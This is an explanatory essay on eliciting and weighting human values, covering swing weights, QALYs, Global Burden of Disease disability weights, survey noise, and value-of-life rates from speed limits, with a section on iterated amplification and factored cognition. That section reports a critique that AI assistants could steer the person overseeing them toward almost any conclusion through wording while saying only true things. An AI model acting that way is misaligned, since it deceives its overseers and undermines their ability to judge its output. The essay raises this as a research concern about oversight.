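The weights in the sum are exchange rates between attributes, and analysts usually find them by swing weighting. A swing is a change in one attribute from its worst available level to its best. Suppose the possible budgets would prevent between 0 and 50 child deaths, relieve between 0 and 20,000 years of hip pain, and save between 0 and 2 million hours. A person imagines a budget with every attribute at its worst level and chooses which swing to make first.

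Say she chooses the pain relief, which gets a weight of 1. She then judges that preventing the 50 deaths would be two-thirds as good, and that saving the 2 million hours would be 2% as good. Dividing these weights by the amounts involved shows that preventing one death is worth about 267 years free of severe hip pain, and relieving one year of pain is worth saving 5,000 hours of waiting. These are roughly the rates in the table. If she had rounded the 2% up to 5%, the value of an hour would have been too high by a factor of 2.5, and people may well be this careless with small percentages.

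The weights make sense only together with the ranges. If the budgets could save 4 million hours, and every hour counts the same, the weight on time has to double. People readily answer questions about which of two criteria is more important, but Morton calls such questions meaningless because they leave out the amounts. For example, the question of whether money or lives matter more can't be answered without knowing how much money and how many lives.

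### Handing the parts to assistants

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a different use of trees. Their method, iterated amplification, is meant to train an AI system on questions that are too hard for any person to judge. It works in a cycle:

1. A person takes a question and breaks it into sub-questions.
2. Copies of an AI assistant answer the sub-questions, and the person uses their answers to answer the original question.
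3. The assistant learns to give that final answer directly, without the sub-questions.
4. The person, now with a better assistant, takes on slightly harder questions.

At first the assistant answers at random, so the person can answer only questions they could answer without its help. If all goes well, the assistant comes to approximate a huge team of people who each work on a small piece of the question. To save human effort, another model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

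Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The assistant learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of splitting and combining per problem, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting instead of a person, so the experiments did not test whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

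The worked example for amplification compares two designs for a public transit system, using a tree of questions much like the ministry's. It begins with usefulness, cost and risks, and works down to questions such as how often the system will break down. The main difference from decision analysis is where people make value judgements. In the ministry's tree, they make them at the leaves, and arithmetic combines the results. In amplification, the person also makes value judgements when combining answers, for instance about which risks are acceptable, and the assistant is supposed to learn them from those decisions. The person can consider things that no formula includes, but nobody has to state an exchange rate, so researchers would have to infer k from the decisions.

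### Does splitting a question improve the answer?

For questions of fact, whether splitting helps depends on the question. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) had 280 people estimate ten quantities, either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying them. They scored each estimate by the factor by which it was wrong, the same measure as k. For six very large quantities, such as the number of car accidents in the US each year, splitting reduced the median error factor from about 27 to about 8. For car accidents alone, the error factor fell from 93 to just under 2.

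For four smaller quantities, splitting raised the median error factor from about 3 to about 10. The worst case was the number of Argentines who move to the US each year, where the error factor rose from 5 to 47. People were as unsure about each part as about the total, so multiplying the parts compounded their errors. For example, multiplying two estimates that are each 20% too high gives a result that is 44% too high.

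The ministry should split a question like "How many minutes would this save nationally?" into smaller ones, because people find it hard to judge millions of minutes but have some idea of how long one visit takes. It should ask directly how long patients wait at a particular clinic.

Value judgements can't be checked against published facts, so most experimenters have measured their consistency instead of their accuracy. Splitting a judgement into smaller ones can make it more consistent by averaging out random errors. If four attributes count equally, and each score has an independent random error of 10 points, the average has an error of 5. The gain shrinks if the errors tend to go in the same direction or if the weights are also unreliable. Ravinder and Kleinmuntz analysed how such errors affect the total, and when splitting reduces them, in *Random Error in Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute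 Utility* (1991).

Ravinder (1992), in *Random Error in Holistic Evaluations and Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility*, then tested this by having people repeat their judgements of options with either three or five attributes. In both cases, judgements that people built up from the parts had significantly less random error than judgements of the whole. Morera and Budescu (2001), in *Random error reduction in analytic hierarchies*, also found split judgements more consistent with the analytic hierarchy process, a method based on comparing things in pairs.

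Other results are less favourable to splitting. An earlier experiment, *A Psychometric Analysis of the Divide-and-Conquer Principle in Multicriteria Decision-Making* (Morera and Budescu, 1998), compared judgements made at different times. On one measure of stability, results from the pairwise method contradicted the principle that splitting a decision helps. On another, making the decision more complex did not affect swing-weighted judgements as the principle predicts. A doctoral thesis, *An Investigation of Decomposed and Holistic Judgments in Multiattribute Decision Making* (1997), also compared decomposed and holistic judgements with an objective criterion, and concluded that how generally splitting helps depends on the measure used.

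People's judgements of the whole can also be steady without being broken into smaller questions. In *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error*, a study in a setting close to the ministry's, people judged air pollution policies by their cost to consumers and by the illness and deaths that pollution would cause. Their direct preferences among outcomes were quite reliable over two weeks.

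Reducing random error also helps little when a project can average answers from thousands of people. Such a project needs question-splitting to reduce the biases those people share, or to let them answer questions they otherwise couldn't. The consistency experiments can't show that splitting does either, since a person can be consistently wrong.

### Working on a piece without seeing the whole

Ought, a research organisation, tested a more demanding form of splitting called factored cognition, which divides a hard thinking task into self-contained pieces that people can solve without knowing what the whole task is. If this works, people could use a tree to answer questions much too large for any one of them to understand.

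In a 2018 trial, 103 programmers worked in relay on mathematical puzzles. Each had ten minutes before handing their notes and code to someone new. Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving math problems by relay* that the programmers started 40 puzzles and solved four in a total of 48 hours of work. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The code for one puzzle still had a mistake in a single line after the last of 41 people had worked on it, because ten minutes was too short to understand the program and find the mistake.

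This is weak evidence against splitting. The players were inexperienced, 15 of the 40 puzzles had chains of five people or fewer, and nobody ran a careful comparison with people working alone. One player recalled making the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

A later trial was more like the ministry's tree. Ought (2020) had an expert read a film review and make a claim about it that was almost certainly either true or false. The expert then built a case for the claim out of smaller claims and short quotations, and a different expert added quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to be valid. A claim passed only if every step did. The trial collected 2,722 judgements on 49 such trees.

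Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full trees, the procedure classified 69% of the claims correctly. It passed 11 claims, 10 of which were true, but rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. The researchers chose the passing mark afterwards to keep false positives low, and at another reasonable setting accuracy was 59%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and the trial was too small to show whether the full trees worked better than quotations alone.

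Longer chains of steps leave more room for mistakes. EleutherAI, a research group, tested the early language model GPT-3 on nested arithmetic. Working step by step raised its accuracy from 15% to 66% on the simplest problems, and from under 2% to 17% on problems with three levels of nesting. Splitting the problems into steps helped at every depth, but most answers to the deeper problems were still wrong because one wrong step makes the final answer wrong.

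In the ministry's sum, a wrong answer about waiting times changes only one term, but errors compound in the products. If a, D and Y are each too high by a factor of 1.5, the value of vaccination is too high by a factor of 3.4. This is a good reason to keep trees shallow where the answers are multiplied.

### Parts that affect each other

Shorter waits at clinics might lead more parents to bring their children in for vaccination. The ministry then can't work out what either programme achieves without knowing how much it spends on the other. Morton compares this to judging coffee without knowing whether milk comes with it, and suggests combining such options into one. The ministry could evaluate a few joint plans for clinics and vaccination instead of each programme separately.

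How much someone values one attribute can depend on another, even when neither attribute affects the other. A house buyer may want a park or a swimming pool nearby, but care much less about the second once they have the first. Morton suggests replacing the two attributes with what the buyer wants from both, which is somewhere to exercise. If no such attribute exists, analysts need a formula other than a plain sum, as with QALYs.

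### Fairness belongs to the whole budget

Suppose two towns have the same number of people in severe hip pain. One budget relieves 300 years of pain in each town, and another relieves 600 in one town and none in the other. The formula gives both budgets 180 QALYs. Many people would prefer the even split, but no question about how bad a year of pain is could reveal this preference, because each one is about a single year. Giving priority to the worst off doesn't account for the preference either, since patients in both towns are equally badly off.

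The ministry can add the gap between the towns as another attribute, but if nobody thinks to do so, fairness has a weight of zero. People may notice the omission only when they see a whole budget, as happened in Oregon after officials ranked medical treatments by formula.

Ought had a similar problem with its film reviews. In one review, a paragraph describes a character's miserable encounters. No single sentence says much about the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is clearly positive, and a few short quotations can't convey that. The essay *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* compares the problem to translation. Translators can apply much of their knowledge only to a whole sentence in context, so they can't use some of it when they work on fragments. People's sense of fairness may work the same way. Christiano, whose proposal the essay criticises, accepted that splitting tasks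 up would lose some abilities, and hoped that a system could recover them by learning from outside sources, including human experts.

### Questions that contain their own answers

Whoever writes the tree can settle the root question without anyone noticing, because the choice of unit largely decides how much age matters before anyone asks. The ministry's table counts the years each child gains. This looks like a fact, but it makes saving a child with 80 years ahead count 16 times as much as saving an adult with five. A table that counted deaths would treat them equally.

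The scale can have the same effect. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, warns that scales based only on the options at hand tend to exaggerate small differences. If clinic waits range from 19 to 20 minutes across the budgets under discussion, such a scale gives 0 points to 20 minutes and 100 to 19. The weight on that one-minute difference should be tiny, but someone thinking about waiting times in general may set it far too high.

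Judges are poor at noticing what a tree of smaller claims leaves out. At one setting, nine false claims got through Ought's procedure, and judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them. One claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement distributed around the world. The judges didn't notice that the smaller claims supported everything except that the reviewer was glad about the politics.

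Iterated amplification can have the same problem whenever assistants summarise their findings for the person deciding. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* argues that assistants could push the person towards almost any conclusion through their choice of wording, even while saying only true things. It adds that a person whose values conflict may settle the conflict arbitrarily, according to whichever values come to mind.

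One safeguard is to have several people who disagree about the budget each write a tree of questions. If the same respondents' answers lead to different budgets under different trees, the people who wrote the trees have partly determined the result.

### If people can only compare

The formula gives every budget a number, but people don't have such numbers in their heads. They can compare options, and they do it best when the options differ in only a few ways. Some theorists doubt that people can also say which of two improvements is larger. Smith and Dyer quote the economist Mark Machina, who wrote that he would "respond to this question by asking what it meant".

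However, a tree requires only comparisons. If a person can rank any two options and her preferences are never circular, then, given some technical conditions, numbers can represent her ranking. If her trade-offs also meet the independence condition, those numbers can be written as sums. Analysts construct the numbers from her choices, so she never has to supply them herself.

For example, researchers could ask her to choose between preventing one child's death and freeing some number of people from severe hip pain for a year. Suppose her choice would switch somewhere between 10 and 10,000 people. The researchers start near 316, the geometric mean of those two numbers, and go higher or lower depending on her answer. If they split the remaining range at its geometric mean each time, four answers narrow it from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of about 1.5. If she answers consistently, an estimate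 from the middle of that range has a k of at most 1.24 as a measure of her own exchange rate. Independence also makes her comparisons easier, because if two budgets do equally well on vaccination, she can ignore it and compare the rest.

Finding the halfway point on an attribute using only comparisons means balancing four options at once, and Smith and Dyer say almost nobody does it. Analysts instead ask directly about the size of improvements, which brings back the assumption that an improvement is worth the same whatever the levels of the other attributes. Dyer has found that people are quite willing to answer such questions.

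The objection still applies to people whose comparisons are inconsistent. If someone would fund vaccination before hip replacement, hip replacement before shorter waits, and shorter waits before vaccination, their choices don't form a ranking that a formula could represent.

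## Asking the small questions and measuring the errors in the answers

Health economists have been asking people to weigh illness against death since the 1970s, and the same person can give quite different exchange rates when the question is asked in different formats. Researchers can use these differences to put a lower limit on k. If two answers to the same question differ by a factor of 4, at least one must be wrong by a factor of 2 or more, because no right answer could be within a smaller factor of both. In general, the limit is the square root of the ratio between the two answers. The actual error may be larger, since both answers could be too high or both too low.

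### Five formats

The table puts severe hip pain through each format. The answers are invented.

| Format | Question | Answer | QALY weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time trade-off | How many years in full health would be as good as 10 years with severe hip pain? | 7 | 7/10 = 0.7 |
| Standard gamble | You face 10 years of severe hip pain. A treatment will either cure you or kill you at once. What is the lowest chance of a cure you would accept? | 84% | 0.84 |
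| Person trade-off | One programme gives 100 healthy people an extra year of life. How many people must another free from hip pain for a year to do as much good? | 400 | 1 − 100/400 = 0.75 |
| Discrete choice | Would you rather live 10 years with severe hip pain or 8 years without it? | 8 years without | Below 0.8 |
| Paired comparison | Who is healthier, someone with severe hip pain or someone with moderate depression? | The person with hip pain | None yet |

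In a discrete choice survey, people repeatedly choose between options that differ in several attributes. Analysts estimate how much each attribute shifts the odds of choosing an option. In a survey about who should get a kidney, for instance, an extra year of life might add 0.1 to the logarithm of the odds and a dependent child 0.5, so a dependent child would count as much as five extra years of life.

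Time trade-offs and standard gambles are slow and difficult to carry out, as Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*. So researchers often give patients a short questionnaire about things like pain and mobility. A formula then converts the answers into a weight, based on trade-offs that members of the general public made earlier.

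### One person, two weights

The time trade-off and the standard gamble can give different results even when the respondent makes no mistakes. Suppose someone values a life at its quality multiplied by the square root of its length, as in Smith and Dyer's example, and rates the quality of life with severe hip pain at 0.84.

In the gamble, both the life with pain and the life after a cure last 10 years, so length cancels out. She accepts the treatment if the chance of a cure is at least 84%, which gives a weight of 0.84. In the time trade-off, she solves √x = 0.84 × √10, where x is the number of healthy years. The answer is about 7 years, which gives a weight of 0.7.

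She therefore loses 0.16 QALYs from the year of pain according to the gamble and 0.30 according to the time trade-off, which is nearly 1.9 times as much. This difference is enough to change the health ministry's decision. A further £1 million of hip surgery relieves 600 years of pain, which is worth 180 QALYs at the time trade-off weight and 96 at the gamble weight, compared with 100 for vaccination.

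The error comes from the arithmetic, which treats every year of life as equally valuable when she values the early ones more. Studies of gambles over survival consistently find that people don't value all years equally, and Turner and colleagues mention this as one proposed explanation for the persistent gap between the two formats. Analysts can reduce the gap by also asking people how much they value additional years.

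The person trade-off has a different problem. One version compares extending the lives of 1,000 healthy people with extending the lives of some number of blind people. Anyone who thinks blind people's lives are just as worth extending will answer 1,000, which implies that blindness is no loss. Another version compares extending the lives of 1,000 healthy people with curing some number of blind people. The same person might answer 5,000, which implies that a year of blindness is as bad as losing a fifth of a year of life. The two versions put the loss from blindness at 0 and 0.2 because answers to the first also depend on whose lives the person thinks should have priority.

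### Turning choices into a scale

Paired comparisons are much easier to answer, but they give only an order. Analysts estimate the distances between options from how often people choose each one. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a way to do this in 1927. He assumed that a person's impression of an option varies from one look to the next, following a bell curve around a fixed position on a scale. Two options swap order more often the closer together they are, so the share of people who choose one over the other shows how far apart they are.

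The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, is similar but simpler. Each option has a strength, and the odds of choosing A over B are A's strength divided by B's. Suppose 75% of people say that someone with hip pain is healthier than someone with moderate depression, and 75% say that someone with moderate depression is healthier than someone with severe depression. Each result is odds of 3 to 1. Multiplying them gives odds of 9 to 1, so the model predicts that 90% of people will say that someone with hip pain is healthier than someone with severe depression. Thurstone's model predicts 91%. AI developers often use the Bradley-Terry model to train reward models on people's choices between pairs of replies.

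Both models measure distance in units of how much people's choices vary. If everybody agrees that a cold is milder than a stroke, the models can't determine how much milder it is, except from comparisons with conditions that lie between the two.

The scale also has no fixed zero, because adding 1 to every score leaves the differences, and so the predicted choices, unchanged. It doesn't include death either, because asking whether a dead person is healthier than someone with hip pain gets no useful answer. Researchers therefore need a separate question that trades deaths against illness. Without one, they can learn that a year of migraine is worse than a year of hip pain, but not how many years of either would be as bad as losing a year of life.

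### Weighing 220 health states

The largest project of this kind is part of the Global Burden of Disease study, an international effort to estimate how much healthy life people lose to each disease. The study uses disability weights, which run from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death, the reverse of QALY weights.

A panel of public health experts assigned the first weights, published in 1993, to six classes of disability. For the 1996 revision, ten health experts judged 483 conditions, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* describes how they used person trade-offs for 22 conditions and placed the rest by analogy. Critics objected that a few professionals, mostly from rich countries, were deciding how bad it was to live with conditions that mostly affect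 people in poor countries.

In *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012) asked the public instead of experts. They interviewed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 people answered online. Respondents read short descriptions of two people in different states of health and said which person was healthier. Interviewers asked each respondent to compare 15 pairs. The surveys produced about 380,000 comparisons. The researchers then used a version of Thurstone's model to place 220 health states on a scale.

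To connect the scale to death, they asked some of the online respondents to compare a programme that saves lives with one that prevents a number of cases of illness. They did this for only 30 states and used the answers to stretch and shift the whole scale to run from 0 to 1. If that shift were wrong by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), a weight of 0.01 would become about 0.02 and a weight of 0.5 would become 0.67. All 220 weights would be wrong, and the paired comparisons would not reveal the error.

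Respondents in different countries agreed surprisingly closely. The scores from each survey correlated at 0.9 or higher with the pooled scores, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. The correlation between the highly educated online sample and the Tanzanian sample, whose respondents had the least schooling, was 0.89. This is good evidence that people in very different places rank health problems in much the same order.

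It is much weaker evidence about exchange rates. A correlation doesn't change if one country's scale is stretched or shifted relative to another's, and the interviewers didn't ask people to trade death against illness. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people in different countries would make such trades similarly. A later household survey in Cape Town, which *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap* cites, produced weights that differed significantly from the global ones.

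Mild conditions have the largest error factors. The weight for severe multiple sclerosis is 0.71, and the ends of its 95% uncertainty range differ by a factor of 1.6. The weight for mild hearing loss is 0.005, and the ends of its range differ by a factor of 6. An error in a tiny weight can still matter a lot when millions of people have the condition.

The weights have changed little since. For the 2013 round, researchers added surveys from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, which brought the total to more than 60,000 people and 235 states. The 2021 round used the same surveys, according to *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*. *Headache disorders and the Global Burden of Disease study* gives the current weight for migraine as 0.441, up from 0.433 in 2012, and for tension-type headache as 0.037, down from 0.040. Researchers in some countries have produced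 their own weights. For *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) surveyed 37,318 people about 231 states.

The state closest to the ministry's example is severe musculoskeletal problems in the legs. Its weight in 2012 was 0.171, with a range from 0.117 to 0.240. If the ministry used that figure for hip pain, £1 million of surgery would be worth 103 years of healthy life, almost the same as vaccination. Anything from 70 to 144 years would be plausible.

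### What the wording does to a weight

Published weights for the same condition can differ by far more than these uncertainty ranges.

| Condition | Earlier weight | Later weight | Gap | Least possible k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 | 1.7 |
| Untreated epilepsy | 0.15 | 0.42 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Acute low back pain | 0.06 | 0.27 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Infertility | 0.18 | 0.01 | 18 | 4.2 |
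| Profound hearing loss | 0.031 | 0.235 | 7.6 | 2.8 |
| Treated spinal cord injury below the neck | 0.047 | 0.298 | 6.3 | 2.5 |

The first four rows compare the weights used in 2004, which came partly from the experts' person trade-offs, with those of 2012. The format, the respondents, some of the definitions and what the respondents were asked to judge all changed. The earlier weights did not clearly separate health from well-being, whereas Salomon and colleagues asked only who was healthier. Many people would say that a blind person can be perfectly healthy, but would still give up a lot to avoid going blind.

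An AI system meant to make people's lives go well needs answers about well-being. "Who is healthier?" is closer to a question of fact, and Turner and colleagues report the criticism that countries agreed so closely only because the question was so narrow.

The last two rows are mostly the result of rewriting descriptions. Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015) ran the four European surveys, reported in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*. They amended 33 descriptions that were inconsistent or left something out. For spinal cord injury, they added incontinence, and the weight rose sixfold. Europeans probably didn't just have different values, because for states with unchanged descriptions, 82% of the European weights fell within the uncertainty range of the 2012 ones. The earlier weight for spinal cord injury was lower because the description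 left out incontinence, not because respondents misjudged the condition.

Descriptions had to be short, 35 words or fewer in the household surveys, so each word matters. In these descriptions, a person with migraine has "severe, throbbing head pain" that causes "great difficulty in daily activities", while a person with a tension-type headache has a "moderate headache" that causes "difficulty". The resulting weights differ by a factor of 12. *Headache disorders and the Global Burden of Disease study* calls it very questionable whether these descriptions capture the conditions.

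Information can also distort an answer. The 2012 descriptions of drug dependence named drug use as the cause, although the researchers deliberately left causes out elsewhere. The weight for opioid dependence was 0.64, compared with an earlier weight of 0.25 for all illicit drug use. Salomon and colleagues suspect that some respondents were expressing moral disapproval.

Rewording a question can change people's answers even when its content stays exactly the same. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they described one response as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble, but only 22% did when it was described as letting 400 people die.

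### Numbers that people barely notice

To connect their scale to death, Haagsma and colleagues asked people to compare two programmes. One prevented 1,000 people from getting an illness that kills quickly, and the other prevented between 1,500 and 10,000 people from getting a lifelong health problem. They varied the size of the second group at random and checked how much it changed people's choices.

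The number of people helped should have changed the answers a great deal. Someone who thinks a condition is 0.3 times as bad as death should prefer the first programme when the second helps 1,500 people (equivalent to preventing 450 deaths), but the second when it helps 10,000 (equivalent to preventing 3,000). Anyone who thinks the condition is between 0.1 and 0.67 times as bad as death should switch. But going from 1,500 to 10,000 raised the share choosing the second programme by only 12 percentage points among people with the least education, 16 in the middle group and 19 among those with the most. The severity of the condition also made less difference than expected.

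Haagsma and colleagues think many people were answering at random. The same question had worked better in the 2012 online survey, where 93% of respondents had higher education and all had volunteered. The researchers therefore discarded these answers and fitted their scale to the 2012 weights instead. Their survey added no new information about how people trade illness against death, so estimates of that trade-off still seem to depend largely on well-educated volunteers.

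If people barely react to the size of a number, the exchange rate a researcher gets from them depends heavily on which numbers the researcher used. Someone who feels equally torn at 1,500 and 10,000 will appear to have a weight of 0.67 in one survey and 0.1 in another. This matters for national budgets, which involve large numbers of beneficiaries and small amounts of benefit.

The order of the two descriptions in a paired comparison mattered much less. Some respondents got the same pair as their first and fifteenth questions. They gave the same answer 75% of the time when the descriptions appeared in the same order, and 73% when the researchers reversed them. About a quarter of these respondents therefore contradicted themselves within one short survey.

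That quarter has at least two possible explanations. Everybody may have a definite view but give the wrong answer by accident about 15% of the time. Or half the people may have a definite view and always express it, while the other half guess. Either would produce 75% agreement. Researchers could tell these apart by asking ten times instead of twice, because about 21% of people would give the same answer every time in the first case and 50% in the second.

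### Answers that change from week to week

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated questions up to ten times. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as the years of life they would gain, how long they had waited and whether they had children to support. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these came up twice in every session. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks.

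On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Someone who does so 20% of the time will give two different answers in about a third of cases when asked the same question twice. Answers were most stable when nearly everything favoured one patient and least stable when the considerations conflicted. People also changed their answers more if they took many features into account or thought for longer, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the changes.

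The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, to see whether the weights behind the answers were changing. The weights changed in different ways for different people. Many of the more stable people relied increasingly on the feature they considered most important. The least stable group, 153 people, kept using many features but changed how much each one counted.

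These changes affect any AI system that learns from the answers. When the researchers trained a small model on each person's choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Predictions for the least stable group also tended to get worse as time passed after training.

A developer then has to decide which answers to use. People who simplified over time may have been tired, which would make their early answers better, or they may have been working out what they thought, which would make their later answers better. Keswani and colleagues point out that even a large number of choices can't distinguish these explanations, because choices don't include people's reasons. The participants were also members of the public considering imaginary patients. The study lasted only days, so it can't show how much moral views change over years.

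### When people can't decide

Most surveys force people to choose. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, examine what happens when someone can't reconcile several priorities. They reexamined interviews from an earlier kidney study and found signs of indecision in 18 of the 20 participants. One said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

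The Bradley-Terry model does not distinguish indifference from anguish. Someone choosing between an old sandwich and a plastic bag is indifferent, and someone choosing between her mother and 1,000 strangers is in anguish, but the model treats both choices as near ties. Flanigan and Si show that it corresponds to a special case of their own model, in which indecision is just random variation between two answers.

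Simulated people answered normally when they had a clear view and otherwise fell back on a rule. Some tossed a coin, some considered only their most important priority, and some favoured whichever patient was most like themselves. The learned weights were wrong by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. The system lost only 0.5% to 2.6% of the value at stake in typical decisions, but 17% to 39% in the worst cases. An AI system that searches for extreme options is more likely to come across those worst cases.

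In one set of simulations, allowing "undecided" as an answer made the weights more accurate after about 25 questions than they were after 100 forced choices, because an undecided answer shows that the person values the two options about equally. The simulated people always reported their indecision honestly, but real people might say "undecided" to avoid thinking.

The paper also proves a more basic limit. Some priorities about the whole pattern of decisions, like the wish to treat two towns equally, can fail to show up in any number of comparisons between individual patients. In the paper's example, someone cares almost entirely about equality and very slightly about favouring her family. The comparisons reveal only the family preference. A system that learns from them will give everything to her family, close to the worst possible result by her own standards.

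### Is there a stable value to measure?

This evidence might suggest that people have no exchange rates until a researcher asks for one, and then make one up from whatever the question brings to mind. Many psychologists believe something like this. If they are right, k has no definite meaning, because there is no right rate for an answer to differ from.

However, people's answers are often coherent, which they shouldn't be if people made them up from nothing. Ricardo Guzmán and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent and strike a balance between conflicting moral values*, asked people how a country should end a war. Bombing civilians would shorten the war and save soldiers, and the country could choose how much bombing to do. The researchers varied how many soldiers' lives each civilian death would save.

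Many people chose a compromise, and their compromises shifted as the number of soldiers saved changed. Their judgments also passed a strict consistency test from economics, which a person passes only if one fixed ranking of outcomes could have produced all her choices. This is hard to explain if people have only a jumble of conflicting reactions.

But passing the test doesn't show that the ranking existed beforehand or will last. Someone who picks an arbitrary rate at the first question and sticks to it will also pass. Guzmán and colleagues propose that the mind constructs a temporary ranking for each dilemma. Their results are therefore consistent with people forming preferences while answering, as long as they do so in an orderly way.

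People's exchange rates are most plausibly ranges rather than single points. Their answers are firm when a question falls outside the range. For example, people in countries including Peru and Tanzania rank health states in the same order when the states differ greatly, and people rarely change their minds about which patient should get a kidney when almost everything favours one of them. Inside the range, answers vary with the format, the wording and the day. Many of these answers are between options that the person values about equally, so a wrong answer does little harm by her own standards. It does more harm when she is torn between two things that both matter enormously.

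### Getting a range from the answers

Researchers should therefore ask about each important exchange rate in at least two formats that rest on different assumptions, such as a time trade-off and a standard gamble. They should also vary the numbers in the questions and check that the answers change in response. If the answers don't change, as in the European surveys, researchers should discard the resulting rate, however many people answered.

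Researchers should also repeat some questions, both in the same session and some days later. Asking for reasons can show whether a changed answer reflects fatigue or a new consideration. It can also uncover priorities that no pair of options would reveal. Flanigan and Si suggest first asking people to state their priorities in their own words, then using those priorities to interpret their choices. They leave the full method to future work, and someone would still have to turn phrases like "treat the towns equally" into mathematics. Reasons can also help researchers correct the descriptions they give respondents. If a respondent says that a spinal cord injury "only" affects walking, the researchers can add its other effects to the description.

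The result should be a range. Suppose the ministry's own surveys put the loss from a year of severe hip pain at 0.30 in the time trade-off and 0.16 in the standard gamble. The 2012 weight for severe leg problems is 0.17 and the European one is 0.13. The range is then 0.13 to 0.30, and its geometric middle is 0.20, which is off by a factor k of at most about 1.5 if the right figure is in the range. Surgery and vaccination are equally good if the loss is 0.17, which is also in the range, so the ministry can't say which should come first. But with logarithmic returns, an error of that size wastes only about 2% of a budget divided between two goods, so the ministry can reasonably split the money without measuring further.

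It couldn't do the same for infertility. The published weights run from 0.01 to 0.18, so even an estimate in the middle of that range could be wrong by a factor of 4. Asking more people the same question wouldn't narrow the range. The ministry would first have to decide whether it wants to know how unhealthy infertile people are or how much infertility matters to them.

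## Weighing life-years against small savings of time

If an AI system saves one second for each of a billion people, it saves 31.7 years in total. To decide whether that is as good as giving one person another 31.7 years of life, the system needs an exchange rate between saved time and life. It also needs to know whether seconds spread over a billion people could add up to something as valuable as a life.

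Saving someone a year of time is different from adding a year to her life. Someone who saves an hour in a queue would have been alive anyway, so she gains only the difference between an hour of queuing and an hour of doing something else. If queuing is half as good as ordinary life, the saved hour is worth half an hour of ordinary life. It could be worth more than a full hour only if queuing were worse than being unconscious.

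Suppose the system can either save the billion seconds or give one patient another 20 years of healthy life. If it counts a year of saved time as a full year of life, it chooses the seconds. If it counts saved time at half that rate, as in the health ministry's table, the seconds are worth 15.8 years and it chooses the patient. It also chooses the patient if it treats single seconds as too small to outweigh years of someone's life, however many people would save one.

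### Rates that people already live by

Governments trade time against lives whenever they set a speed limit. In 1987 the US Congress let states raise the limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour, and 40 did. *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2002) found that speeds rose by about 3.5% and fatality rates by roughly 35%. In the 21 states with complete data, travellers saved about 125,000 hours for each extra death.

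A companion paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2004), explains the method. Drivers slow down on dangerous roads, so speeds and deaths look unrelated in a simple comparison. The change in the law altered speeds for a reason independent of how dangerous a road was. Each resulting 1% rise in deaths came with a fall of about 0.1% in travel time. Before the change, people in these states spent 1.18 million hours on rural interstates for every death there, so each extra death came with a saving of roughly a tenth of that time.

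The states that raised the limit presumably thought the time saved was worth more than the lives lost, so they valued a life at no more than 125,000 hours. This assumes that legislators knew about the deaths and voted as a typical driver would have wanted. Ashenfelter and Greenstone find both assumptions plausible, since a well-known report had set out the effects and no state went back to the old limit. When they valued the time at the average wage, the states together accepted about $1.5 million per death, but the data are noisy, and estimates for single states ran from below zero in Arkansas to $9.7 million in Wisconsin. If police moved patrols from the interstates to more dangerous roads, deaths on those roads may have fallen, and the states would then have gained more hours per life lost than the estimate suggests.

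The values that the US government uses to judge transport projects give a different rate. The value of a statistical life is the total amount that a large group of people would pay to prevent one death among them, when nobody knows whose. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to reduce their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, the value is $13.7 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) uses this figure and values an hour of a traveller's time at $21.80. Dividing the first value by the second gives 628,000 hours per life, or about 72 years of saved time. California's transport department, Caltrans (2026), lists a higher federal value of $28.20 for personal travel between cities and notes that the federal guidance doubles the value of time spent waiting.

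| Source of the rate | Hours worth one life | Lives that a second for a billion people is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limits after 1987 | 125,000 at most | 2.2 at least |
| Federal values, waiting | 314,000 | 0.88 |
| Federal values, travel between cities | 486,000 | 0.57 |
| Federal values, local travel | 628,000 | 0.44 |

A system would let two people die to save a billion people one second each if it used the speed-limit rate, but not even one if it used any of the federal rates.

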